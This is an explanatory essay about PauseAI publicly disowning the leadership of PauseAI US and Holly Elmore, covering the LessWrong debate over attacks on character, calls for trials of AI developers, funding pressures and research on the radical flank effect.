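Bensinger could apologise on his own behalf because he had been speaking for himself. Harsh words are harder to take back when the person posting them runs an organisation, especially one that shares its name with others. Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that the organisation no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. One recipient posted the email on LessWrong, calling the situation confusing for volunteers and newcomers, and readers argued at length about whether PauseAI had done the right thing.

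The title of the LessWrong post was broader than the decision. PauseAI disowned only the leadership of PauseAI US, mainly its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, and told supporters in the United States that it looked forward to building more with them.

### One name, two organisations

Holly Elmore led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023, according to *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky* by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and volunteers for PauseAI US. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In her profile on the institute's site, *Holly Elmore*, Elmore says that after the letter she saw something she could do that nobody was trying.

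PauseAI US first worked through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money for a newer group. By December 2024 it had its own tax-exempt status, as Elmore told potential donors in her *AMA* thread. PauseAI said in 2025 that its national groups typically have their own legal entity, website and social media accounts, and decide strategy for their own countries. In November 2025, PauseAI still gave PauseAI US as its example of a national organisation in its network and listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters.

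Elmore ran a separate organisation, so PauseAI presumably couldn't dismiss her or take over her accounts, but it could tell people that she didn't speak for it. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, did this in their 2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They noted at the top that it did not concern PauseAI US, "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

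Few outsiders could have known that Elmore's US group was separate from PauseAI. WXXI News' *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026) promised a discussion of the strategies of "an organization called PauseAI", with Elmore as the guest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls her the founder of PauseAI's "US branch", which suggests that a head office is responsible for her. Even Shapira, who volunteered for her group, began his interview by calling her the founder of PauseAI.

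Elmore has also left the "US" out of the organisation's name. On the Effective Altruism Forum, she once told someone she thought was threatening to withdraw support that "PauseAI doesn't need you". A bystander objected that the person had made large personal sacrifices to work on AI and had worked with one of Elmore's staff on a project about grassroots advocacy.

### Similar plans, different allies

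Both organisations want an international treaty to pause frontier AI, say they are committed to nonviolence, and work mainly on showing politicians that voters care. Elmore said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that she had expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting directly against the industry. It now mainly connects constituents with their elected representatives, and she has moved from San Francisco to Washington to be closer to that work.

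PauseAI US disagrees with Da Rui and Fournes about the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. On its Every.org donation page, PauseAI US predicts that most of its good effects will come from moving the window, because this makes more moderate safety measures possible even without a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes want to leave stretching the window to "radical activists" and have PauseAI do a different job.

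They describe that job using a scheme by Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist who thought lasting movements need people in four roles. In their version, Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers, such as MIRI, draft policy and brief officials. Rebels use defiance to force the issue onto the public agenda. Change Agents organise concerned citizens into a bloc that politicians can see and count.

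PauseAI wants to be a Change Agent, but Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to take it for a Rebel because it holds protests. They say the protests show how many people care and how seriously. They warn that a Change Agent with a Rebel's reputation would lose credibility and make it harder for ordinary people to express concern. This is a real danger for a movement whose best-known American figure denounces people by name.

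The organisations also want different allies. Da Rui and Fournes appealed for support to people who already work on existential risk from AI. Elmore had given up on many of those people. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that she no longer thought it worth her time or energy to try to convince effective altruists. She predicted that the movement would eventually split into factions for and against the AI industry. She also told Shapira that she doesn't trust people who are reluctant to stop a "speeding train with no brakes".

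So Elmore was attacking people whose help PauseAI still wanted. She no longer expected to persuade effective altruists, but if one stopped listening to her, PauseAI might lose a donor.

### The rule about character

In the email, PauseAI endorsed pointing out harmful actions and condemned attacks on people's character. It argued that such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence, both in principle and in their results. It also said that it would not win by vilifying the people it was trying to bring to the table, and that a movement that relied on personal drama and shaming would never become broad or sustainable. PauseAI also thought the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause, and wanted to make it easy for people with other views to come round.

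This went further than PauseAI's published values in May 2026, which included no rule about character. In the closest items, PauseAI asked members to be friendly and to be reasonable, taking extra care "to not look crazy". Under honesty, it promised not to sugarcoat its message, which Elmore could have quoted in her own defence. By September, a commenter related the new rule to numbered items on nonviolence, intellectual rigour and inclusiveness in PauseAI's statement of values, so PauseAI had apparently revised the list.

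In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that Elmore responded on X with the word "Sellout", which is one of her best-known posts. PauseAI's rule would allow her to say that taking the job was harmful, but not to call him a sellout for it. She told Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. This is character criticism, a judgement of what kind of person someone is, but it is based on an action that readers can check. In the same conversation she called another Anthropic employee one of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever, which readers have no obvious way to check.

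Shapira made a similar distinction on LessWrong. He often agrees with Elmore's judgements of people when she gives her reasoning, but he thinks she sometimes judges from subjective impressions, without enough argument to convince a neutral reader. He said he had raised this with her on his podcast and that they still disagreed.

The reasoning he has in mind is roughly that AI will probably kill everyone if companies continue like this, that a particular person is helping them continue, and that this person is therefore doing wrong and is a bad actor. Another commenter denied that the last step follows, arguing that it matters whether the person knows the work is wrong, and that this is hard to establish because people deceive themselves. The commenter added that such self-deception is also a moral failing.

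Another commenter proposed that organisations should stick to observations and leave judgements of character to individuals. PauseAI can verify that OpenAI's board had the power to fire its chief executive, and that Sam Altman stayed in the job after the board tried to fire him, but not what all its members think of Altman's trustworthiness. The commenter also worried that when an organisation makes a statement about someone's character, many people repeat it as a party line, although nobody can know another person's inner life. The proposed rule is more practical than PauseAI's because it lets members say what they think, but it would have helped PauseAI only if readers had treated Elmore's personal account as separate from her organisation.

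### How a personal account becomes an organisation's position

Elmore doesn't appear to separate her own statements from those of PauseAI US. A commenter reported that she considers her criticisms of individuals representative of the organisation, and pointed to her phrase "the founder is the startup". That is understandable in such a small organisation, where the staff list in her *AMA* thread has three names. PauseAI US can hardly have a public personality distinct from that of its director, who appears on podcasts and posts constantly.

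But people also judged the rest of the movement by her posts. One British commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because, not knowing the details, they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. They thought it was a poor way to work towards an international treaty, and the hostility made them uncomfortable about saying they belonged. They said quite a few others had told them something similar. Another commenter realised, on reading the email, that they had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of things the American group had done.

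The press made the same connection. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reported that "PauseAI" had co-organised a protest with someone who, according to another protest group, Stop AI, later made threats against AI companies. PauseAI US denied this, saying that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began and that it was committed to nonviolence. Readers of the guide had no reason to think that the report concerned only the American organisation.

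The two organisations also shared credit. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of PauseAI's appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, quoted the note about a "distinct entity" and doubted that the public sees the groups that way. The commenter wrote that when PauseAI does something good, it reflects well on PauseAI US. This helps to explain why both groups would want to keep the name.

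The note drew more criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter there believed that PauseAI's leaders were trying to be good people in a tough situation, but that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without understanding what its "US branch" had done. The commenter said that Elmore's conduct had been widely discussed and that one sentence about a separate entity was not "remotely sufficient". The commenter also thought PauseAI's history would not be complete or candid without a fuller account of how the two groups had developed together, and recommended "greater candor and proactive disclosure while seeking funding".

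PauseAI had told readers the truth about its legal structure, but the commenter wanted to know about a relationship that the structure didn't describe. Any fuller answer would have meant either defending Elmore's conduct or criticising her, a fellow leader, while asking for money. PauseAI chose to criticise her in the email.

Commenters also discussed whether PauseAI should change its name. One worried that a change would leave the brand to PauseAI US and so reward what PauseAI saw as bad behaviour. The same commenter acknowledged that PauseAI controls only its own name, and thought changing it would be a good step if the two groups needed separate brands. Another imagined a funder arranging a deal in which Elmore would give the "PauseAI US" brand to the international organisation, start a group with a more polemical name and agree to be "like 10% more cautious about criticizing people".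 After the email, the two groups still have nearly the same name, so newcomers have to find out about the break for themselves. Such a deal would at least have addressed that problem.

### Right to leave, wrong reason

Many people on LessWrong approved of the break but rejected the explanation given for it. Yudkowsky wrote that PauseAI had legitimate reasons for cutting ties, and denied that this was "petty infighting". Asked whether he accepted the stated principle, he said he was not endorsing every paragraph, but that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to leave and would probably change his name to do it. Elmore had publicly criticised him for some time, so he was not a neutral judge.

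The person who had asked him thought it absurd to treat attacks on character as a kind of violence, arguing that people can't cooperate ethically if they can't evaluate one another's characters. Others thought avoiding such attacks was a good rule of thumb but too broad to be a fixed rule. One commenter wished that PauseAI had simply said that PauseAI US's leadership was obnoxious and counterproductive. Another, who wasn't a fan of Elmore, said that harmful actions are some of the best evidence about a person's character.

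A sympathetic reader suggested that PauseAI might have chosen such a broad principle because it objected to Elmore's whole manner, which it could describe only by listing many incidents. On this view, such a list would have looked personal and petty, and people expect organisations to justify decisions like this by principle. This guess would explain why the rule covers so much that PauseAI probably doesn't object to. The email contained almost none of Elmore's own words, as one reader noticed, so supporters had little means of judging whether her conduct justified the break.

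That reader quoted a post in which Elmore argues that it is wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them. She wrote that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique" because the people who reject it don't want to hear that they are doing wrong. The post resonated with the reader, who nonetheless thinks it can be reasonable to work at an AI company almost exclusively on safety.

The rule also had defenders, one of whom compared the situation to marriage counselling. Counsellors, this commenter said, often find that a marriage can survive complaints about what a spouse does but seldom survives one spouse insisting that the other is a bad person. The commenter still wasn't sure the rule suited campaigners, since an overly polite movement may look as if it doesn't believe its own warnings. The comparison also assumes that both sides want to preserve the relationship, so it fits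 PauseAI's dealings with safety researchers who might support a pause much better than its dealings with a company it hopes to stop.

### Those who thought PauseAI timid

Other readers thought worse of PauseAI because of the email. One had hoped it could do much better than PauseAI US and now thought it might be worse, because it seemed afraid of upsetting big funders and their political allies. This reader was also baffled by the phrase about bringing people to the table. If it meant people who worked at AI companies, the reader saw no reason for a popular movement to negotiate with them and thought they should have the same vote as everyone else.

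A commenter who had some contact with Fournes guessed that he meant neither Altman nor a negotiating table. PauseAI has used the phrase more broadly elsewhere. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes the group's work as bringing "all stakeholders to the table" by democratic means, including protest, and names industry along with citizens, civil society and politicians. The sceptic was therefore right that the phrase covers the industry, though inviting an industry into a public discussion gives it much less power than a veto would.

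Another commenter predicted that if AI causes mass unemployment or a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, most Americans will find Elmore's posts level-headed, and PauseAI will look naive for having ruled out criticism of people's character. The commenter preferred a more agreeable tone, but disliked the idea of pushing out nonviolent critics for harshness when prominent people in AI safety have done things the public would find far more off-putting than insults on X.

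### People who said Elmore had attacked them

One commenter said Elmore had an ongoing pattern of harassing and psychologising them, and asked others to read the phrase "attacking people's character" in that light. They said she had compared them to a defender of slavery after they attended a conference, along with dozens of other LessWrong users. They wrote that they were "so, so tired" of people who thought this might be acceptable.

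Another participant, who had read the posts, defended Elmore, saying she was responding to a post that seemed friendly to AI companies and that its writer only later called a joke. The participant had not recognised the joke either and didn't blame her for taking the post at face value. The target replied that anyone who ignored the comparison with slavery was not discussing the matter seriously. Both may be right, since Elmore could have misread the post honestly and still have responded far too harshly.

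One reader, who normally doesn't comment on LessWrong, wrote there that Elmore had strongly implied that a pseudonymous writer was deliberately promoting violence. The reader said Elmore had also accused the writer of being behind accounts that had threatened her, and had explained in private messages that she needed to call such people dangerous to protect her reputation. Outsiders can't check those messages, and someone who has received threats understandably wants to find out who is behind them.

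Some of what commenters remembered about Elmore was inaccurate. One wrote that after the first protest she had said she would never work with Shapira again, then added a correction after Shapira said they had made up. Another admitted attributing to Elmore something that somebody else had done. A thread full of people who already have a low opinion of someone is likely to contain such mistakes, and only some will be corrected.

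### Whether a call for trials is a call for violence

PauseAI's appeal to nonviolence led to an argument about an essay in which Elmore discusses trials for AI developers. She imagines a disaster that persuades the world to pause AI, and asks what should happen to the people responsible. She expects them to say they broke no law, and answers that the Nuremberg defendants said the same. Shapira describes the essay as Elmore's case for jailing AI company employees.

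One commenter considered this a call for indirect violence by the state, because it covered safety researchers as well as everyone else at the companies. The commenter also thought it would discourage safety researchers from writing papers that PauseAI could show politicians as evidence for stopping AI development, since they have little reason to help a movement that intends to put them on trial if it wins.

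Another participant was astonished that anyone would call a criminal trial violence, since societies use trials to avoid violence, and thought most people would expect the state to prosecute someone for building a machine that might kill everyone. Opponents replied that the word "Nuremberg" suggests something other than an ordinary trial. One cited Julius Streicher, a Nazi propagandist whom the tribunal convicted only of crimes against humanity and sentenced to death, although his propaganda had been legal. Habryka answered that the Nuremberg judges had no existing legal framework, so complaining that they applied new law missed the point.

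The participants turned out to agree on much of the substance. The main defender of trials said that any court should apply existing law, such as the law on reckless endangerment. If starting again, the defender would have asked for prosecutions under current statutes and new laws against dangerous AI systems, without mentioning Nuremberg. One critic still advised against punishing past work, citing military thinkers such as Sun Tzu and Thomas Schelling on the danger of leaving opponents no way out. The critic would leave almost everything done before 4 September 2026 unpunished and enforce any new laws after that.

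The argument weakens PauseAI's claim that attacking people's character is incompatible with nonviolence, at least as a general principle. Someone can call for lawful prosecution, and criticise the defendants harshly, without encouraging anyone to hurt them. But PauseAI had particular reasons to be careful. Transformer reported that the man accused of the attack on Altman's home had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally.

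### Did funders force the break?

The commenter who found PauseAI timid also blamed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on existential risk. According to the commenter, the fund had blocked all grants to advocacy, including PauseAI's, as well as anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined to include "jokes in which a fictional character advocates for violence". The commenter thought these restrictions had probably made PauseAI overcautious. Another reader argued that a break with PauseAI US could hardly be petty if big funders avoided PauseAI because they disliked PauseAI US.

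PauseAI's incentives would depend on which of the two supposed restrictions the fund adopted. If the fund excludes all advocacy, PauseAI would remain ineligible however politely everyone behaved, so breaking with Elmore would not bring the fund's money back. If it excludes only what it regards as encouragement of violence, PauseAI might gain by distancing itself from someone who writes about Nuremberg trials. The fund could settle this by publishing its full rule. The commenter's account is second-hand and includes only part of the definition, so it is weak evidence that the fund stopped supporting all advocacy, and weaker evidence that this caused the break.

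The same fund's support for PauseAI US was unreliable before 2026. Elmore wrote in her *AMA* thread that the group had received some of the fund's early "speculation grants" and then nothing in its main round. A rejection in one round doesn't amount to a ban, and not every funder had abandoned advocacy. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US to raise public awareness and build community engagement.

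That grant was larger than PauseAI's average annual budget. Da Rui and Fournes reported that PauseAI had operated for three years, in more than 15 countries, on under $600,000 in total, and that its money would run out in October 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the British group's costs at about £100,000 a year, with PauseAI Global funding it only until the end of June 2026 and nothing confirmed after that. PauseAI therefore had good reason to worry about any donor whom Elmore might put off. The shared name arguably cost PauseAI money, but the email's stated reason and a financial reason could both be true.

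### Since the break

Several commenters expected PauseAI US to suffer most. One thought it might close for lack of money, because many people were already unhappy with Elmore and losing PauseAI's endorsement could be the final straw. But within a few weeks, PauseAI US had brought volunteers to Washington for its conference, PauseCon DC, and sent them to meet their representatives.

Elmore told Shapira that the visits took place about four days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about AI, and that congressional offices were suddenly far more receptive. Some asked her group to explain what kinds of legislation existed. Shapira described calls with senior congressional staff who had ruled out a treaty a few weeks earlier. After Coxon's resignation, they wanted to know how much money the government should give the US AI Safety Institute, which tests AI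 models. These are the campaigners' own impressions, and both credit Coxon for the change, but they suggest that congressional offices cared little, if at all, about what PauseAI thought of Elmore.

In that interview, Elmore corrected Shapira when he introduced her as the founder of PauseAI. She said she founded PauseAI US, "that's our full name", and that there were PauseAIs in other countries. She now had reason to make the distinction, as da Rui and Fournes had when they were raising money. In his notes, Shapira linked to PauseAI's email and to an essay in which Elmore argues that rival groups in a movement should not simply get along.

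Elmore later criticised Yudkowsky, saying that his public behaviour alienates people PauseAI US needs to reach and makes it harder for her to do public AI safety work. PauseAI had made much the same complaint about her. Yudkowsky holds no position in her organisation, and she can't control what he posts. Shapira answered that people were asking too much of the man who had laid the foundation for the movement, and that he and Elmore were in danger of becoming the "circular firing squad" they had warned about.

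## The case for harsh criticism

Elmore rejects the idea that people with similar aims should avoid quarrelling in public. The title of her essay on rival groups refers to the Judean People's Front and the People's Front of Judea, tiny rebel groups in Monty Python's film *Life of Brian* that have almost identical aims but hate each other more than they hate the Romans. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore said that conflicts between people who agree on almost everything may be the most real ones, because the only disagreements left are the ones that matter.

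For her, that disagreement is about who decides. She wants elected governments to stop the companies until people know how to build such systems properly. She thinks Anthropic's safety staff are trying to reach a world of very powerful AI without asking who would control it, which she calls a coup against everyone on Earth. Someone who believes that won't see those researchers as allies with a different strategy.

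### Why Elmore gave up on politeness

Elmore regards the situation as an emergency. She told Shapira that her p(doom) was probably 50–60%, though she doesn't really think in such numbers and would find the risk intolerable anyway. She also said she couldn't wait for events to prove her right, because the delay would harm many people.

Elmore says she tried the polite way first. She had worked at Rethink Priorities, whose main client was Open Philanthropy, so she knew how to suggest a new cause to the grantmaker. She says its staff gave her nonsensical reasons for not pursuing a pause, although it paid for quick studies of much stranger causes. The staff may remember this differently. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she called herself hypocritical for telling people they couldn't change AI companies from inside while she was still trying to change effective altruism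 from inside.

She thinks polite criticism is easy to ignore because its targets have an answer ready. She told Shapira that if she humbly asks whether they have considered the danger, they reply that they have been thinking about AI safety for ten years and recite the company's reasons for building AI. Her main example is Joe Carlsmith, who published a long essay about his decision to join Anthropic. In her view, the essay listed every reason not to go, and readers congratulated him for going. She thinks he treated weighing the objections as a substitute for acting on them. By calling someone a sellout, she hopes to hit "a sensitive place" and make them reflect. If they are good people, she reasons, they will care more about the consequences of their work than about the insult.

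She doesn't claim to have planned all this. She admitted to Shapira that she says many things with more anger than necessary, and that she no longer takes replies on X because she gets too heated there.

The examples she gave him don't show her targets changing their minds. She criticised the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz for gushing about Anthropic's models while warning that AI may kill everyone. By her account, he said her criticism had been tough on him and dwelt on how unfair she had been. Carlsmith still works at Anthropic. She offered no example of a target who had left a company, though a few cases can't prove that shaming never works, and people who quietly reconsider may not tell her.

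Elmore has better evidence that she influences bystanders. In *The moral critic of the AI industry*, the interviewer felt some sympathy for Carlsmith until Elmore's post made them ask whether that was too forgiving. The interviewer found her judgements clarifying even for people who disagree with them.

Targets may respond worse to harsh criticism than bystanders do, partly because people can resent being judged. In 2012 Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked some meat-eaters to imagine how vegetarians would judge their morals. Those participants then rated vegetarians less favourably than other meat-eaters did. An actual insult would probably not make people more receptive than this imagined reproach did. The study measured opinions of the critics, though, and people can dislike a critic and still change what they do.

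A LessWrong commenter made a different argument for harshness. Another participant had suggested that advocates use a short, inoffensive script to ask people close to AI research to support a halt or defend their work in a debate. The commenter replied that people who really thought somebody was about to kill them wouldn't stop there, so listeners would conclude that the speaker didn't mean it.

### Donations and volunteers

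Elmore also argues that public callouts bring in donors and volunteers. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter found this plausible. They thought an antagonistic tone attracts people who care about AI risk but are tired of the movement's professional manners, because it shows them there are others they could organise with.

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore projected an annual budget of $440,000, more than twice what PauseAI has spent in an average year, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. But American charities have access to many more wealthy donors, so the comparison can't show how much money the callouts attracted.

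Callouts may also drive donors away. One reader who objected to *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* had given PauseAI $30,000. PauseAI US could learn more by comparing donations and sign-ups in the weeks after a prominent callout with those in ordinary weeks, and by asking former donors why they stopped. That would cover only its own income, though, and other organisations could lose donors because of the same posts.

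### The benefit of the doubt

When Shapira said that critics should give people the benefit of the doubt in public, Elmore answered that the AI industry depends on this, because nobody has to act while everybody waits for proof of bad intentions. She calls the habit "toxic charity". In her view, people and companies do misrepresent their motives, and a debating rule against saying so protects them.

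Gabriel Alfour's essay on how to think about enemies drew a similar lesson from LessWrong users' support for AI companies they had bad feelings about. A LessWrong commenter accepted that calling developers evil closes off communication and polarises people, but was willing to do it anyway. The commenter wrote that the two sides had been talking with mutual respect for a decade, and that well-meaning people had taken jobs inside the companies to nudge them.

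Elmore gave Shapira a more specific example. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, once argued to her that conditional commitments, like those in responsible scaling policies, were a better route than a pause. She says that Anthropic has since dropped such commitments twice and that Hubinger still works there.

If these accounts are right, the field trusted the companies too much and sent them too many recruits. This history supports withdrawing help much more directly than it supports contempt, because the field could have withdrawn its help politely. Career advisers could have stopped recommending jobs at OpenAI without insulting anyone who took one, and a critic can report a broken commitment without judging the character of the person who broke it.

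Elmore also wants to be free to guess at motives. She told Shapira what she thought Dean Ball, a policy writer who had recently joined OpenAI, privately believed about himself, and said only Ball would know if she was right. Shapira said it is unfair to make such guesses in public even if there is only a 1% chance that they are wrong, and that the speaker should at least label them as guesses. He thought that if she made ten, she would surely get one or two right and some wrong. He also values her moral argument about joining AI companies, and worried that people who resent the psychoanalysis then overlook it.

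Elmore replied that Ball acts on his motives, so his audience needs to know about them. That is a reasonable argument for raising the possibility, but it doesn't help the audience find out whether she is right about his motives. Ball would probably deny the claim whether or not it was true. Readers who already trust Elmore will believe it and others won't, but both groups can check a quotation.

Elmore has faced this kind of criticism herself. After she had to correct the description of one of her protests, another advocate drafted a post about it. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she wrote that the draft hurt her because it read as "an accusation of lying or manipulation". She called this silly, saying she had made an unfortunate mistake and tried hard to fix it. Her defence may well be accurate, but readers would have to accept an innocent explanation that only she can fully confirm, and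 she doesn't give people at AI companies the same benefit of the doubt. She could answer that she corrected her error while they are continuing with theirs, a difference in conduct that readers can see for themselves.

### From a dangerous project to a bad person

Shapira thinks many of Elmore's judgements of character rest on reasoning he shares. Written out, it has two premises followed by two inferences:

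1. Building superintelligence risks everyone's death.
2. This person is helping to build it.
3. So this person is acting wrongly.
4. So others may condemn this person, and not just the action.

Some of the people Elmore condemns accept that the danger is real. Carlsmith, for example, wrote that there is a significant chance that the technology AI companies are building will wipe out humanity's whole future. People who think the risk is 2% will resist the argument more, but a 2% chance of killing eight billion people who haven't agreed to it is still too large to dismiss. They would have to argue that the benefits justify imposing the risk, or that stopping would be more dangerous. It also matters which systems the argument covers. Shapira considers the race to superintelligence extremely reckless but thinks today's models have done more good than harm so far, while Elmore thinks that stopping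 now is the only way to learn to stop.

It is harder to say who counts as helping. An engineer who trains larger models clearly does, but a researcher who studies how models deceive people might be making a dangerous product easier to sell, or producing the evidence that persuades a government to ban it. Elmore's criticism extends well beyond employees. Her post condemning defence of the companies also said it was wrong to have friends with a stake in disempowering or destroying humanity. She told Shapira that commentators such as Mowshowitz make it acceptable for people who worry about AI to feel warmly towards the companies.

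Shapira then asked why she hadn't condemned him, even though he praises Anthropic's coding tool and invests in AI stocks such as Google. She said that investing was "playing with fire" and morally corrupting, but that his programme doesn't promote new models. When he suggested that she was giving him immunity because they had known each other for years, she said she could be. Another LessWrong commenter proposed thinking in degrees. Someone who objects to factory farming may think it wrong to eat the meat, worse to praise it to a large audience, and worse still to work on the farm. In the same way, a critic can judge an enthusiastic customer of an AI company less severely than one of its engineers, while still recognising that the customer does harm.

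Whether helping is wrong depends on what would happen otherwise. Anthropic staff usually justify their work by saying that China or a less careful company would build the technology anyway. Elmore, in *Holly's basilisk*, calls this the "Anthropic Defense" and summarises it as "the counterfactual made me do it". She objects that this reasoning never requires Anthropic to behave more than slightly better than its worst competitor, and she told Shapira that the staff can make up whatever alternative suits them.

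Her objection shows that the excuse is convenient, but not that it is false. A cautious person can do good inside a dangerous industry, as safety inspectors do. But inspectors answer to somebody outside the company and can usually point to things they have stopped. The reader who thought it reasonable to work on safety at an AI company would also accept a job there with a detailed public commitment about how one would use one's leverage. Shapira said he would at least want permission to state on his public profile that he works at Anthropic and that somebody should stop it. Conditions like these would let outsiders judge whether an employee was making a difference. After what happened to Anthropic's commitments, Elmore might reasonably trust only a condition that the employee can enforce alone, such as a promise to resign.

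Acting wrongly may not make someone a bad person. The commenter who questioned this inference thought it matters whether the person knows. But people can know about the danger without knowing that their work is wrong. Carlsmith knew about the danger when he joined Anthropic, and he joined because he thought that, on balance, he could do some good there.

Criminal law separates these cases better than the online argument did. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. An employee who expects a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has clearly noticed the risk. Whether that employee is reckless depends on whether the risk is unjustifiable, which depends in turn on the disputed question of what would happen otherwise. An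 employee who has honestly studied the question and put the risk far too low may be mistaken without being reckless or negligent.

The same commenter thought that over time everyone involved looks either self-deceived or content to do wrong, and counted self-deception as wrong too. People do deceive themselves, and a very large salary makes it easier. But if a critic treats every sincere denial as self-deception, nothing the accused says can count in their favour. Behaviour over time is better evidence, such as whether an employee who promised to leave if the company dropped a safeguard actually leaves when it does.

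A rule that condemns only those who know the risk would also have the bad side effect of making frank employees easier to condemn than silent ones. Carlsmith supplied the evidence against himself by writing openly about the danger. Elmore avoids this problem by holding both kinds of employee equally responsible. She told Shapira that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who talks about the company as a business, is as culpable as her brother Dario, who talks about the danger. That is a fair judgement of responsibility, but she still aimed her most famous insult at someone who had explained himself at length.

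The argument therefore supports saying that some people are doing grave wrong, and that a few of them know enough to deserve personal blame. It doesn't support calling anyone a "bad person", which usually implies something more, such as that the person is a liar or can't be reasoned with.

### Whether harsh speakers make room for others

Shapira, arguing from his own experience, defends Elmore mostly for her effect on people who already half agree with her. He said that when she makes ten points against someone, he may find two or three good ones that nobody else had dared to make. On LessWrong, he added that people generally don't think certain thoughts until someone gives them permission by voicing them, and that he can advance faster because she has gone further.

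Another commenter asked whether anyone had written a convincing argument that such condemnation moves the Overton window, and doubted that it had done much for animals. A third replied that Shapira was describing a special case of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. This commenter thought scholars of social movements roughly agree that it works, but didn't have a high opinion of the field's standards.

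The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in the 1980s. He studied donations to American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside funding for moderate groups grew as other groups became more radical. This is consistent with the claim that militancy brings in money, but the money went to the moderates, and much else changed in those years that may also have affected donations.

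Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose demands and tactics varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands didn't have this effect.

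Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more. The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Nearly everyone in Britain could hear about the protests, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and something else might have affected those who paid attention.

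In Germany, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared people whom a national survey happened to interview just before climate protests with people it interviewed just after. Across 24,535 interviews, concern about climate change averaged 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests. The protests included ordinary marches and civil disobedience. Brehm and Gruhl found no group that became less concerned.

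However, in six experiments with 3,399 participants, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protest actions, such as blocking highways and vandalising property, reduced support for the movement that carried them out. Readers also felt they had less in common with the protesters. Together with the 2022 experiments, this suggests that a harsh group may help moderate groups in the same movement while making itself less popular.

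The evidence from animal advocacy is also mixed. One of the 2022 experiments concerned animal rights and found the benefit to moderates. The research organisation Social Change Lab surveyed the British public about a protest at the 2023 Grand National horse race. At first, people who had heard about the protest showed worse attitudes towards animals, but the difference had faded six months later. The protest disrupted an event, so the survey doesn't settle the commenter's doubt about abrasive condemnation of individuals.

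None of these researchers tested what Elmore does. They studied motorway blockades, property damage, marches and similar protests, and measured survey answers about organisations, movements or causes. They didn't ask whether participants would donate or volunteer, or whether the protesters' targets changed their minds. Elmore mostly uses words, and her demand for a treaty is the same as PauseAI's. If radical demands alone don't help moderates, it isn't obvious that lawful insults would help them.

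The studies also didn't include a radical group that condemns moderate ones. Just Stop Oil blocked roads but didn't publicly accuse Friends of the Earth of selling out. Elmore criticises MIRI, Yudkowsky and Coefficient Giving as well as the companies. A listener who believes her has a reason to trust those organisations less, which could cancel what they gain from looking reasonable beside her. Experimenters could test this fairly cheaply by adding a condition in which the radical group criticises the moderate one.

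Any benefit also depends on people telling the groups apart. Participants in the experiments knew they were reading about two organisations, but the British commenter who hesitated to join PauseAI UK thought Elmore's approach was PauseAI's own, which made PauseAI seem more hostile. The two groups were therefore badly placed to benefit from the contrast before they split. Another LessWrong commenter described an arrangement in which an extreme organisation could widen debate and a moderate one could use the space, under a tacit understanding between their leaders. PauseAI's public disendorsement may create the separation this needs, but PauseAI clearly wasn't acting on such an understanding.

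### Trials for AI developers

*Holly's basilisk*, in which Elmore compares AI developers to the Nuremberg defendants, is named after Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that tortures people who didn't help create it. Elmore thinks some people in AI fear missing out on a superintelligent future but never consider how a world that had paused AI would treat them. She predicts that if a survivable disaster brings about a pause, the public will also turn on those responsible, perhaps in "the Berkeley trials". She argues that the companies are supplying evidence against themselves by describing the danger while pressing ahead. She writes that people who endangered humanity will go on trial and probably to jail.

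She was milder when she spoke to Shapira, telling him that she wasn't advocating executions or vigilante justice and that any trials should be international. She thought it would be just to jail people who knowingly create such a risk, but that prosecutors might sensibly waive jail for anyone who helped make the world safe. She said the essay was a prediction that people will want justice, and that she wrote it mainly so that employees would imagine this future and leave. She cares about punishment only as far as it prevents the disaster.

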